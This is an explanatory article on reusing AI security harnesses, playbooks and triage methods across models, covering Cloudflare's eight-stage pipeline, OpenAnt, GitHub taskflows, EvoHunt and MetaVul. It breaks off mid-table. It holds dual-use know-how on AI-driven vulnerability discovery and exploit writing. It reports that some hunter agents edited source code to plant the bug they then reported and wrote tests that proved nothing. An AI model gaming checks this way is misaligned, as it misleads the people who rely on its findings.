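# Reusing security prompts, harnesses and triage methods across AI models

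## What are security prompts, harnesses and triage methods?

Security prompts, harnesses and triage methods are tools for finding software flaws with AI. A prompt is the written instruction given to a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text and code. A harness is the software around the model that supplies it with files and tools, runs its commands and stores the results. Triage means sorting the reported flaws, by hand or with models, to determine which are real and which to fix first. During 2026, researchers and companies published a growing number of these tools. They had developed many of them on one of the most capable models of the day, and some of these groups then ran the same tools on other models, including cheap ones and ones that anyone can download.

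### A missing length check

A hypothetical program displays pictures whose file format allows a caption, preceded by a number giving the caption's length. The program reserves 256 bytes of memory for the caption, then copies in as many bytes as that number specifies. The programmer forgot to check that the caption fits. If someone sends a picture with a 5,000-byte caption, the program writes thousands of bytes past the reserved space and overwrites whatever is stored next to it.

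A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something its developers meant to prevent. A proof of concept is an input or program that shows the flaw is real by triggering it, such as a picture file that crashes the viewer. An exploit uses the flaw for an attacker's purpose, such as running commands on the victim's machine. Writing an exploit can be hard even when the flaw is known. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. When asked to write exploits, the same model produced two that worked, after several hundred attempts costing about $4,000. Both worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's usual protections.

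The flaw in the picture viewer is a zero-day as long as the maintainers don't know about it. Once they publish a fix, it is an n-day for everyone who hasn't installed the update. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes n-days as more dangerous in some ways, because the fix shows attackers where to look.

Now suppose that another part of the viewer rejects every picture with an overlong caption before the copying starts. Nobody can then trigger the flaw, so a report of it is a false positive. A reader can establish this by tracing the code backwards, but it is usually quicker to build the program and feed it the bad file. This execution check looks for an actual crash or security violation, so the verdict does not rest on a model's opinion. AddressSanitizer, a standard detector for memory errors like this one, stops a program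 when it accesses memory it should not. Carlini and colleagues wrote that all 112 Firefox bugs they had sent to Mozilla, the browser's maker, proved genuine.

Triage means judging whether a finding is real, new, serious and worth fixing before the others. A real flaw may not be serious, and Ben Asher and colleagues conceded that some of their Firefox test cases had no bearing on security. The picture viewer's flaw is urgent if the program opens attachments from strangers. If the program only opens files it wrote itself, an attacker has no way in. Someone may also have already reported the flaw.

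The meaning of "triage" varies. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026), a guide for security teams, separates verification, which confirms that an attacker could exploit a finding, from triage, which removes duplicates and ranks what is left. The triage instructions that accompany the guide cover both steps, and this broader meaning is more convenient. "False positive" also has more than one meaning. One team in the guide had a false positive rate of 40% even though its proofs of concept ran as intended. The developers who owned the code had rejected the findings because they did not fit the project's threat model, meaning its assumptions about who might attack and what an attacker controls. Two published false positive rates may therefore measure different things.

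The guide also helps explain why triage gets so much attention. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in open-source software and knew of patches for 97 of them.

### Model, harness and playbook

An AI system that audits code has three layers, and people often change more than one of them at a time. The clearest definitions come from researchers at the University of Sydney, the University of Warwick and UC Berkeley. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, presented EvoHunt, a system in which AI agents write and revise their own audit instructions. (An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools as it goes.)

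The *model* is the language model itself, which reads code and reasons about it. The *harness* gives the model access to the code, a command line, an isolated place to run programs and some way of managing its limited memory. By this definition it supplies the means of working and leaves the audit method open. The method is the *playbook*: which parts of a program to inspect first, when to stop searching and start testing, how to reject a nearby bug that nobody can exploit, what evidence a report needs. Wang and colleagues write a playbook as

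P = (workflow, knowledge, validation)

and a single audit as

run(G, P, case) → (trace, artifacts, evidence).

Here *case* is a copy of the software and an environment to run it in. The trace is the log of what the agent did, the artifacts are its findings, and the evidence is the output of whatever it ran. G is the model and the harness together. If a researcher keeps G fixed and changes the playbook, P, any difference in the findings comes from the playbook, apart from chance. When G changes, it is harder to separate the model's effect from the harness's, because a new model often comes with a new harness.

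In the picture viewer, the model identifies that a number from the file controls the copying and that nothing limits it. The harness compiles the viewer, opens the bad picture and returns the crash log. The playbook might direct the agent to start with code that reads outside files, trace every length field to where the program checks it, and report a flaw only if it crashes the unmodified program. Each layer can fail separately. A weak model may miss the flaw even when it reads the faulty line. A strong model without a harness can flag a possible flaw but cannot test it, and with a harness but no playbook it may use up its budget on the menu code.

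Wang and colleagues let the agent report a finding only if it has a root cause, an impact, a condition that connects the two, and supporting evidence. A crash does not qualify without an explanation of how an attacker could benefit from it. For the viewer, the four parts would be the missing comparison, the overwritten memory, the fact that a stranger can choose the caption's length, and the crash log.

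Playbooks are easy to move between systems because they are mostly ordinary text. A packaged playbook is often called a *skill*. In the tool that Nesbitt (2026) describes, each skill is a folder of files that a user can change in a text editor. In practice, playbooks and harnesses are less distinct than their definitions suggest, because a harness that a company publishes usually contains a playbook. For example, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare started with a skill of about 450 lines and later built a large harness around it. According to Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), the original prompts remain in that harness almost unchanged.

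"Harness" also has an older meaning in fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program many generated inputs until something crashes. There, a harness is the small test program that passes those inputs to the code, and "test driver" is a less ambiguous name for it. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, uses "harness" in much this older sense, for code that an AI workflow produced to confirm a flaw. Anthropic's researchers often call the harness around a model a "scaffold".

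A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. It is usually closed, so customers use it through its developer's service. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Transfer means taking a harness, playbook or triage method refined on one model and using it with a different one. The first model is called the teacher and the second the student. For example, Wang and colleagues took playbooks that had evolved on larger models and gave them to two small open-weight Qwen models.

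### From a single script to published harnesses

In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan found a zero-day in Linux with almost none of this tooling. He had been auditing ksmbd, the Linux kernel component that shares files over a network, and had already found one flaw by hand. It was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, Heelan (2025) describes giving about 3,300 lines of the surrounding code to OpenAI's o3 model and repeating the query 100 times. The model found the flaw in 8 runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 runs out of 100, and the older Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines. It found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but its other reports included the zero-day, a second use-after-free that he had not known about.

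Heelan summed up the set-up as "no scaffolding, no agentic frameworks, no tool use". That is a fair description of the harness, which was only a script that repeated the query. But he also supplied something like a playbook. He selected the code, told the model which class of bug to look for, explained how ksmbd works and who might attack it, and asked it to stay silent rather than raise false alarms, though he had not tested whether this wording helped. He also triaged the results, which contained roughly one useful report for every fifty useless ones. A good deal of the skill in that find was therefore his. His comparison of three models is still informative because the code and the prompt stayed the same. The gap between 0 and 8 successes is probably not luck, although the gap between 3 and 8 could be.

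Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access for defensive work to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to have a head start.

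The method behind the announcement was simple. Carlini and colleagues put the target program in a container with no internet connection, started Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, and gave it a paragraph that essentially said "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." They also added a ranking of files by how likely each was to contain bugs, and a final agent to review the reports. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in an earlier Firefox exploit experiment. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

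In June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it moved the project's members into a verification programme with three tiers of access for security professionals.

Within weeks, Mythos Preview had a rival in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported on tests of the two models by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, but did better on a range of shorter hacking exercises, some of which involved finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic had estimated that competitors would need six to 18 months to catch up. The security writer Bruce Schneier noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*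 (2026) that AISI had found the two comparable and that GPT-5.5 was generally available.

The network test does not fully support that headline. The simulated attack begins after the intruder has gained a foothold, and the network has no active defence, so the test measures something other than finding flaws in source code. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. "Comparable" therefore applies to the versions that AISI tested first, in the spring of 2026.

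A series of published methods followed. On 20 May the Dutch security firm Hadrian released OpenHack, shortly after finding hundreds of issues in a dozen open-source applications that the Dutch government uses. Hadrian's *OpenHack* (2026) credits the result to a commodity model, a handful of instructions and a harness. The package runs inside any of several existing coding harnesses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenHack* (2026). Anthropic published its guide a week later, with skills and a sample pipeline, and EvoHunt, Cloudflare's skill and Nesbitt's tool appeared in June. The payments company Visa released its own method in July, according to a running list kept by the blogger ndurner, who considers the attention to Mythos a distraction because plenty of other models are good enough. In August the researcher writing for APNIC described a workflow that had used Opus 4.6 to find a previously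 unreported flaw in a media framework, and a later run that used no Anthropic model.

### Who publishes, and why

Individual researchers, security firms, universities and large technology companies publish these materials for different reasons. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, gives public-spirited reasons. Its *Community-powered security with AI* presents GitHub's framework as a way to write down security knowledge in plain language and share it, and *How to scan for vulnerabilities* argues that more users and contributors will mean vulnerabilities are removed faster. Wang and colleagues released their materials so that others could check the results.

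Other reasons are practical. Cloudflare advises treating models as interchangeable parts, observing that developers who built tightly around one model had already seen it withdrawn or overtaken. It published its skill as a starting point for other teams and invited them to compare notes. Kai's *An open security harness that runs on your own models* (2026), which comes from a vendor, gives confidentiality as the reason, since a company that runs the harness on its own machines never has to send its source code to anyone else.

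Many of the claims about how well these methods work, and on how many models, come from organisations that benefit when people adopt them, though this doesn't make the methods themselves worse. The README of Anthropic's *Defending Code Reference Harness* (2026) describes the code as "a reference, not a product" and directs readers who want a managed service to the company's paid one. GitHub's version requires a licence for its Copilot assistant. Ben Asher and colleagues remark in a footnote that their advice should apply to any language model, but give no comparison to support this.

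The Firefox experiment suggests that much of the skill lies in the model rather than in a method that others can copy, since exploits rose from 2 to 181 when Mythos Preview replaced Opus 4.6. Cloudflare's evidence is more mixed. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that other frontier models in the same harness found a fair number of the same bugs, and fell short mainly when they had to combine several bugs into one working attack. The distinction matters for controlling access. A developer can hold back a skill that lies in the model by choosing its customers, as Anthropic did in April 2026, but a method fits into a few hundred lines of text, and nobody can restrict who uses it once someone has published it.

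## How does a shared security harness work?

Cloudflare's harness is a good one to follow closely because the company has described it twice. In May 2026, after running Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own repositories (a repository holds the files of one software project), Cloudflare described the harness's eight stages. It had changed some of them by the time it published a longer account in June. Cloudflare didn't include the harness's code with either account, so anyone who wanted the full harness had to rebuild it from the description.

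### One finding, eight stages

Suppose the picture viewer's caption code is in a library, a package of code that several programs share, and the same company's email program also uses it. Nobody has noticed the missing length check.

The first stage, *recon*, starts with only the library's source code. Several agents read it in parallel and write a document that covers how to build the library, where outside data enters and what an attacker might target. They also queue tasks, each pairing one class of attack with a hint about where to look. Cloudflare supplies about ten classes, such as memory corruption and injection (where a program runs an attacker's input as a command), and the agents can add more to suit the code. For this library, one task might be to look for memory corruption in the caption reader, with pictures from strangers as the input. The tasks are narrow because a model told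 only to find vulnerabilities in a repository tends to search without focus.

In the *hunt* stage, an agent called a hunter takes that task from the queue. Around fifty hunters typically work at once, each with a handful of helpers, and they account for almost all of the computing cost. The hunter reads the caption code and sees that nothing limits the copying. It then compiles a fragment of the library and attacks it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a crash does no harm. Cloudflare got its biggest jump in quality from giving hunters a sandbox. Before filing anything, the hunter has to state who the attacker is and which boundary the attack crosses. Here, a stranger who sends a picture can overwrite memory in the recipient's program. The hunter passes on that statement with a proposed patch and a test that triggers the flaw in the unmodified code.

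To stay on their task, hunters can also start a sibling agent to look into anything odd they notice in neighbouring code, and add requests for missing tools to a wishlist. The harness reruns the task once a person has supplied what was missing. One request read, "I need a FreeBSD VM to confirm this PoC end-to-end." Agents wrote to this list 25,472 times across 128 repositories.

In *Validate*, ordinary code first checks that the files cited in the hunter's package exist and that the patch and test are well formed. Then a separate agent, with a different prompt, rereads the library and tries to disprove the finding. In this example, it looks for an earlier check that rejects long captions and finds none. It cannot file findings of its own, so it has no reason to start hunting for bugs. Cloudflare made this stage strict because some hunters had edited the source code to make their exploit work,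 then reported the bug they had just created. Others had written tests that proved only that a function for running commands runs commands.

In May, Cloudflare recommended using a different model for this reviewer as well. By June, it was running one model for discovery and another for the separate triage system that follows.

*Gapfill* queues new tasks to cover what the hunters left out. The harness keeps a grid with areas of the code along one side and attack classes along the other, and gapfill targets the cells that still seem to have had little coverage. This is needed because models tend to drift towards kinds of bug they have already found. After finding the caption flaw, they might keep looking for memory errors and never examine how the library fetches pictures from web addresses.

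Another hunter may have found the same missing check through the code that makes thumbnails. *Dedup* merges the two reports, since one repair would fix both. Cloudflare expected this step to be easy but needed dedicated agents for it, because comparing file names or wording could not show whether two reports had the same root cause.

In the *Trace* stage, the harness assigns one agent to each program that uses the flawed library. The agent uses an index of which code calls which to check whether outside input can reach the flaw. It can in the viewer, which opens attachments, but not in the email program if that program uses the library only for its own icons. Cloudflare called this the most important stage. If outside input can reach the flaw, the harness queues new hunts in the affected program.

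In May, the *feedback* stage queued those hunts. By June, the trace stage had taken that over, and feedback was rewriting the prompts of waiting tasks in response to failed validations, repeated misses and hunts that had ended too quickly. In the *report* stage, an agent used to write the final report in a fixed format and correct its own formatting errors, but now a script does this without a model. The stages from gapfill onwards run in a loop while hunting continues, so a flaw found late still goes through all of them.

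### Why the notes are outside the model

A model can only work with the text that fits in its context window, and source code, tool output and the model's own reasoning all take up space there. Cloudflare estimated that one coding agent working on a 100,000-line repository usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of the places worth checking before the window fills. The agent then has to compress its history and can lose earlier findings.

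The harness stores everything in a database. Each stage writes its results there, indexed by run, repository and stage, and the next agent gets only the part it needs. Cloudflare tries to keep each agent below 25% of its context window. If a run crashes after five hours, it loses only the task in progress. Cloudflare advises building the database before running many agents in parallel.

Stored records can still be wrong. A model provider's error message sometimes arrives as ordinary text in a response marked as successful. A harness that checks only that marking will record a finished hunt with no findings, just as it would for clean code. Cloudflare's harness now checks the response text, and it repeats any hunt that found nothing.

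Memory between runs also matters because one run misses a lot. *security-audit-skill*, Cloudflare's documentation for its published skill, reports that a single run found roughly half of what repeated runs found in total. The true share is lower, since repeated runs don't find everything. The skill keeps a ledger of the areas agents have covered, which later runs use to find gaps. Later runs reuse a past result only if the relevant code has not changed.

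GitHub's researchers reached a similar design after finding that a model given one large prompt with many steps skipped some of them. GitHub splits the job into *taskflows*, files that list tasks in order, and uses a database to carry results from one task to the next. The researchers found this useful even with models that have larger context windows, because they could see which task had gone wrong and fix it.

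### How other harnesses divide the work

All of these designs break a program into small questions, but they differ in how they do it. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) uses ordinary program analysis. It extracts every function in a repository and maps which functions call which. It then marks the functions that accept outside input, such as those that handle web requests, and follows the calls from there. It drops the functions it doesn't reach and packages each remaining one with the functions it calls, up to three levels deep by default, so that a model can judge it without loading the rest of the repository.

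Across eight open-source projects, the first filter reduced 64,132 functions to 2,281 before any model read the code. Claude Sonnet 4 then explored the code around each remaining function and kept 586 that looked exposed to attack. Claude Opus 4 flagged 376 of those as potentially vulnerable. Opus then played a remote attacker who had a web browser but no administrator password. The attacker had to try several approaches and harm someone other than themselves, which left 190 findings. Finally, Sonnet built a small isolated environment and wrote a test for each finding, and the tests reproduced 144 of them. The whole evaluation cost $1,461. Korda and Evron estimate that it would have cost about $23,700 without the first filter.

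The saving is large, but it depends on an accurate map of calls. Analysis of the source text can miss connections between functions that exist only while a program is running. Korda and Evron measured how much code the filter removed, but not how many real flaws were in that code. The 144 reproductions also warrant some caution, because a model wrote the tests, and Cloudflare's experience shows that such tests can succeed without proving anything.

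GitHub lets the model divide the code by purpose. One task identifies the separate applications in a repository, and others record where each application accepts untrusted input and what an ordinary user may do in it. The model then suggests likely kinds of vulnerability in each part, and a new task with an empty context audits every suggestion. GitHub's researchers had already succeeded in using a model to sort unreliable alerts from a conventional scanner, and this design imitates that work, with the model's suggestions replacing the alerts. Across about 40 repositories, the model made 1,003 suggestions, from which the researchers eventually considered 19 findings serious enough to report.

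Knowing what a program is for helps a harness find flaws that don't cause a crash. In one configuration of the chat program Rocket.Chat, the login code started to check the password but didn't wait for the result and treated the unfinished check as a pass, so any password worked. GitHub's taskflow found this flaw by reading the code. The researchers then set up the program and wrote a proof of concept themselves to confirm it. A harness that detects only memory crashes would have missed the flaw.

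In Hadrian's OpenHack, a program first crawls the source code and groups thousands of individual hits into *routing units*, such as a login flow or a file parser. A model acting as the routing agent then pairs units with experts, which are sets of written instructions for one type of flaw. Each pairing becomes a *scenario* with a single question to answer. The software does not record the plan if the routing agent gives no decision on an important unit. A separate agent later decides whether each candidate becomes a finding. Every step produces a file, and under the normal workflow a person approves each move to the next phase.

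Each of these designs uses static analysis, the automated inspection of code without running it, differently. Cloudflare gave its hunter agents access to the scanner Semgrep, but in a month of runs they never used it, and instead read the code and ran it. It is hard to tell whether this counts against OpenAnt's approach, because Cloudflare's agents could ignore the scanner, whereas OpenAnt's analysis determines what its agents see.

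### What counts as a finding

Semgrep, the company behind that scanner, compared nine public tools in July 2026. *Comparing Open-Source AI Code Security Harnesses* (2026) sorts them into harnesses that try to crash the program, skills that guide an existing coding agent, and hybrids that combine static analysis with a model. Semgrep has a stake in the last group and was about to announce its own product. The comparison is still useful, mainly because it shows that "finding" means different things in different tools.

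Anthropic's reference harness counts a reproducible crash as a finding, while the Visa Vulnerability Agentic Harness (VVAH) counts a candidate that has survived its pipeline's checks. In eleven stages, VVAH models the threats, sends each candidate to a second reviewer that tries to refute it, and proposes and assesses a fix, all without running any code. The numbers of findings from these tools therefore can't be compared, even when the tools use the same model on the same program.

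| Design | Smallest piece of work | What counts as a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's harness | One attack class in one area of code | A flaw with a working test that a second agent failed to disprove |
| Korda and Evron's OpenAnt | One function with the functions it calls | A flaw that survives a simulated attack, after which a container test tries to reproduce it |
| GitHub's taskflows | One suggested issue in one component | A realistic attack scenario with file names and line numbers |
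| Hadrian's OpenHack | One attack surface, one expert, one question | A candidate that a separate triage agent accepts |

The most common feature of these tools is that they separate discovery from checking. Semgrep found this separation in almost every hybrid, and many hybrids use a different model for each job. The crash-seeking harnesses tend to use one model for both, presumably because a crash is harder to dispute. These harnesses were also the hardest to use in practice, because many models' safeguards block exploit writing and the user needs special access.

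Security tools now differ little from one programming language to another. Cloudflare scans Rust, Go, C and several other languages without tuning its harness for any of them. Korda and Evron used one detection prompt for six languages, although their software still needs a parser for each. Older scanners took a lot of work to extend to a new language, but in these systems the model does most of that work.

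Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, offers a collection of about 40 plugins for specialised jobs such as reviewing cryptographic code. Auditors combine the ones that suit the case, which makes the collection looser than a pipeline. One plugin, the *agentic actions auditor*, checks automated GitHub workflows that include AI agents to see whether a stranger's text could end up in an agent's prompt. It lists when it should and shouldn't be used, followed by "rationalizations to reject", the shortcuts in reasoning by which an auditor might dismiss a real problem.

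### Swapping the model

A harness sends requests to its model through an API, an agreed format for requests between programs, so the simplest way to switch models is to change the address those requests go to. In GitHub Security Lab's *seclab-taskflows*, one setting holds the address of the AI service and another holds the access key. The default is GitHub's own model service, and users can switch to another by changing the address setting, without editing the taskflows.

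A gateway goes further by putting many companies' models behind a single address. The harness sends every request to that address, and the gateway forwards it to the model the user has chosen. OpenRouter is one such gateway. CodeCome, a small harness on ndurner (2026)'s list, can use OpenRouter because its author built it on OpenCode, a coding agent that could already connect to it.

Redirecting the calls works only if both sides use the same request format. OpenAI alone has two, Chat Completions and Responses. *seclab-taskflow-agent*, the program that runs GitHub's taskflows, supports both and lets the user choose one for each model.

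Other harnesses assign a model to each stage. *audit*, by the developer evilsocket, is a public reconstruction of Cloudflare's pipeline that lists the model for every stage in one settings file. By default, Claude Opus 4.7 does recon, validation and tracing, and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 does the rest, so the hunter and its reviewer are different models from the same company. As published, the program uses a Claude subscription, so switching between Claude models is easy, but using another company's model would take more work.

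Kai combines models from different suppliers. In its largest published test, Claude Opus 4.6 directed the run, the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 served as the sub-agents, and GPT-5 judged whether the harness had found the known flaws. In August, Visa (2026) similarly announced that VVAH users could now switch to OpenAI's models or any others "through configuration rather than code changes". The wording suggests that switching used to take more work.

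A skill leaves the choice of model to the coding agent that reads it. OpenHack has no model of its own and runs in any agent that can read a text file called AGENTS.md and follow its checkpoints. Cloudflare's published *security-audit* skill avoids any one product's vocabulary. In it, a "parent" coordinates, a "research agent" explores and a "general agent" investigates, and the skill includes instructions to substitute the platform's equivalents. It is written for platforms that can run several agents in parallel.

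Google says of *Mantis*, its collection of security skills, that "Any coding agent framework should work." The examples it names, including Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI, are Google's own. A skill that loads in another agent is portable only in a narrow sense, and users still have to test how well it performs there.

### What depends on the model

A shared harness depends most obviously on the model's context length, which is measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Under Cloudflare's 25% rule, a model with a million-token window could use 250,000 tokens on one task. A model with a 128,000-token window could not load that task, and the rule would limit it to 32,000. Someone would have to split the work into smaller pieces, which would make a flaw that spans two pieces harder to see. OpenAnt's packages are small, but Korda and Evron report that some still exceed the window when a function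 is very large or its chain of calls is very deep.

The format of tool calls matters as well. A model can't run a program directly, so it writes a structured request, and the harness carries it out and returns the result as text. If the model misplaces a bracket or invents a field, nothing runs. evilsocket gives every stage a schema, an exact description of the fields its output must contain, and sends malformed output back for repair. This helps the harness work with models that make formatting mistakes, but repairs require extra calls.

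It is less clear how much depends on the wording of the prompts. Cloudflare adjusted its first skill until it found real bugs, and still tests each prompt change on a dedicated repository. Much of the wording in these methods corrects a habit that someone noticed in a model. GitHub's researchers saw their model begin auditing when it was only supposed to suggest issues, so they told it not to. They also told the auditing model that it was fine to find nothing. GitHub collected its published figures with models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, and a model from another family may not have the same habits. The added instructions would then be harmless at best, and might make a cautious model reject real flaws.

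Models also differ in when they stop. In Cloudflare's harness, the frontier models that fell short of Mythos Preview often stopped after describing a bug, without determining whether it could be exploited. Depending on the model, hunters start sibling agents in anywhere from almost none to about a fifth of tasks. A user who changed only the model could get a much narrower search without any error message.

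Cloudflare's published skill tries to limit this by telling the agent to end a full audit only when all the reports are written and pass their checks, or when it has recorded the run as incomplete and given the reason. The instruction ends, "Never stop mid-phase." Unlike a check in ordinary code, such as the one that repeats empty hunts, this instruction works only if the model follows it.

The rest of a harness is easier to reuse with another model. A database of past findings is readable whichever model produced them. A sandbox runs a test the same way for every model, and a picture file that crashes the viewer will crash it whichever model made the file. Report formats carry over as well. Cloudflare's skill includes small programs that check, without using a model, whether findings and coverage records have the required form, though they cannot check whether a finding is true.

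Keeping the same model is also only a partial safeguard. Cloudflare points out that providers can change a model's settings, including how much effort it puts into an answer, without changing its version number. Unlike a playbook alone, a harness that checks its results in code will detect some of these changes.

### How the methods change in public

Turning Cloudflare's original skill into a system that covered 128 repositories took about six weeks. Most of that work was mechanical, with each phase of the skill becoming its own agent. Recent versions of the published skill add instructions for cloud services, mobile apps and software releases, a limit on the number of agents, and strict rules for running untrusted code.

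The copies have developed separately. The May post described the architecture but did not include the prompts, so evilsocket wrote new prompts for all eight stages, as well as the schemas and the controlling program. Evilsocket's version has weaker isolation than Cloudflare's design. Hunters work in separate folders with no operating-system-level barrier, and the documentation recommends using a disposable machine for untrusted code. Cloudflare's current skill forbids running such code without a proper sandbox and has the agent mark the finding as needing validation instead.

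*poki*, a plugin for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, contains a security skill whose files have the same names as Cloudflare's. Its developer added Joern, a program for querying how data moves through code, to use in hunting and validation, although Cloudflare's hunters ignored that kind of tool. Semgrep keeps its own version of Anthropic's reference harness, which Anthropic does not maintain.

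Visa's harness, VVAH, has also been reused. Taneja and Kumaraswamy (2026) announced it on 10 June in *Visa Releases Its AI-Powered Cyber Defense System to Open Source* and invited security teams to adapt the code and contribute improvements. By July, Semgrep listed the project as closed to outside contributions. Its licence still allowed people to copy and change the code, and one developer who considered VVAH expensive to run used it as the basis for a Claude Code skill. The developer called the result pretty effective, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

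A conversion like this changes how the method runs as well as what it costs. According to an AI-written table on Semgrep's page, a standalone pipeline makes its own model calls, has its own isolation and can run unattended. A skill uses the coding agent's model and whatever isolation the agent provides, and it needs the agent to run it. Semgrep expects many companies to keep building their own versions because the field is moving too fast for one public harness to become the standard.

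## Does a method refined on one model improve another?

A model that finds bugs with a borrowed method might have found them without it, so a fair test runs it on unseen cases both with and without the method. Two studies did this. EvoHunt (Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested playbooks for auditing whole repositories, and MetaVul (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, October 2026) tested instructions for judging one function at a time. The borrowed method usually helped in both studies, though some of the gains are small enough to be due to chance. The better scores also came with more false alarms in EvoHunt and more missed flaws in MetaVul.

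### How the methods evolved

Wang and colleagues built their cases from GitHub's database of advisories, which are public records of known vulnerabilities. They kept only flaws rated high or critical that an outsider with few or no privileges could exploit and that the team could reproduce in a local container. They used the 813 advisories from 2023 to 2025 for training and the 371 from January to April 2026 for testing. Splitting by date imitates real use, where a playbook written from old flaws has to help with new ones. About a quarter of the test repositories had also appeared in training, but with different flaws.

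EvoHunt's playbook starts empty. In each round, a discovery agent follows the current version to audit up to ten new cases and a few similar older ones, spending at most two hours on each. An evaluator compares the findings with the advisories, which the discovery agent never sees, and describes what went wrong. A reviser then edits the playbook, turning the failures into general guidance and leaving out repository names and exploit strings.

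In the round after an edit, the old and edited versions both audit the same fresh batch, and EvoHunt keeps whichever scores higher. Finding the right flaw counts for 70% of the score and reproducing it for 30%. Using a fresh batch makes EvoHunt less likely to keep an edit merely because it fits the cases that prompted it.

Wang and colleagues ran this loop once with GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness and once with the open-weight GLM-5.1 in the OpenCode harness. Each run accepted 38 revisions. The finished playbooks had 1,616 and 2,177 lines. The month of subscriptions for both runs cost about $1,400.

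To move a finished playbook to a student, Wang and colleagues froze it and added an *adapter*, a short document about how that particular student should carry it out:

P(s→t) = P*(s) ⊕ A(t)

P*(s) is the frozen playbook from the source (the teacher), A(t) is the adapter for the target (the student), and ⊕ means that both go into the prompt as separate sections. The adapter starts empty and grows through rounds of practice in which the student audits training cases. The reviser looks for places where the student departs from the playbook and may edit only the adapter. A length limit keeps the adapter from becoming a copy of the playbook or a list of memorised cases, and EvoHunt rejects any edit that lowers the score on a small validation set by more than a fixed tolerance.

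MetaVul applies a similar loop to a much smaller program, which it calls a harness. The program is a Python file, initially 151 lines long, that gives the model one function with reasoning instructions and extracts the model's verdict. Because the model gets no repository to explore, this is closer to a playbook than to a harness like Cloudflare's.

In each round, an optimizer agent reads the earlier versions, their scores, and each verdict alongside the correct answer, then writes a new version. A separate detector running the same model applies it to 404 functions, made up of 202 pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired counterpart. The detector starts afresh for every function and sees no labels or earlier results.

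Ceka and colleagues ran the search with four models: Inkling-Small, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3. They allowed 15 rounds, but the Opus search ended after four because of subscription limits, and the GLM search ended after eight because it had stopped improving. Together the searches produced 40 usable new versions. For the final tests, they used 430 other pairs from PrimeVul, a benchmark of real flaws in open-source C and C++ projects. The optimizer never had access to these pairs.

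### What the scores measure

EvoHunt's main score is the share of test advisories for which the agent found the target flaw. A finding has to identify the same component and the same root cause as the advisory. Write S(G, P, C) for the score of agent environment G (the model and its harness) with playbook P on test cases C, and ∅ for an empty playbook. Wang and colleagues then define three quantities:

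direct gain = S(G(t), P*(s), C) − S(G(t), ∅, C)

adapted gain = S(G(t), P(s→t), C) − S(G(t), ∅, C)

residual gap = S(G(s), P*(s), C) − S(G(t), P(s→t), C)

The direct gain is what the student gets from the teacher's unmodified playbook, and the adapted gain is what it gets from the playbook and adapter together. The residual gap is the difference that remains between the student and its teacher. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to the model and harness, but the formula can't rule out that a better playbook or more practice rounds would close part of it.

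The score is strict because it gives no credit for real flaws other than the target. One run counted as a failure even though the agent found a different flaw that later became a confirmed advisory. EvoHunt has led to 28 confirmed vulnerability reports across 18 open-source projects, so a low match rate doesn't mean the rest of its output is worthless.

GPT-5.4 judged all the findings, including those from its own runs. It ran the proofs of concept in an isolated workspace before accepting claims that they worked. People then checked 1,574 of its verdicts for consistency with the evidence and the scoring rules, but did not reread the full logs. GLM-5.1 scored higher than GPT-5.4, so there is no obvious sign that GPT-5.4 favoured its own findings. But a few borderline verdicts could change the results noticeably when a student has only a handful of matches.

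MetaVul needs no judge for its main score because the right answers are known in advance. For a detector f and N pairs, with v(i) the vulnerable function in pair i and p(i) its repaired version, pairwise accuracy is

PairAcc(f) = (1/N) Σ 1[f(v(i)) = 1 and f(p(i)) = 0]

where f returns 1 for "vulnerable" and 0 for "not vulnerable", and the bracket counts 1 if both conditions hold. A detector that flags everything catches every flaw and still scores zero. A detector that tosses a coin for each function scores 25% on average.

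### Gains on the borrowing models

EvoHunt's two Qwen students were Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, both running in OpenCode. Qwen3.6-27B uses all 27 billion of its parameters for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion, so it takes less computation to run.

| Student | Playbook | Targets matched, of 371 | Matches with a working exploit | Share of the gap to the teacher closed |
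|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 9 | 8 | |
| Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-5.4's | 19 | 17 | 71% |
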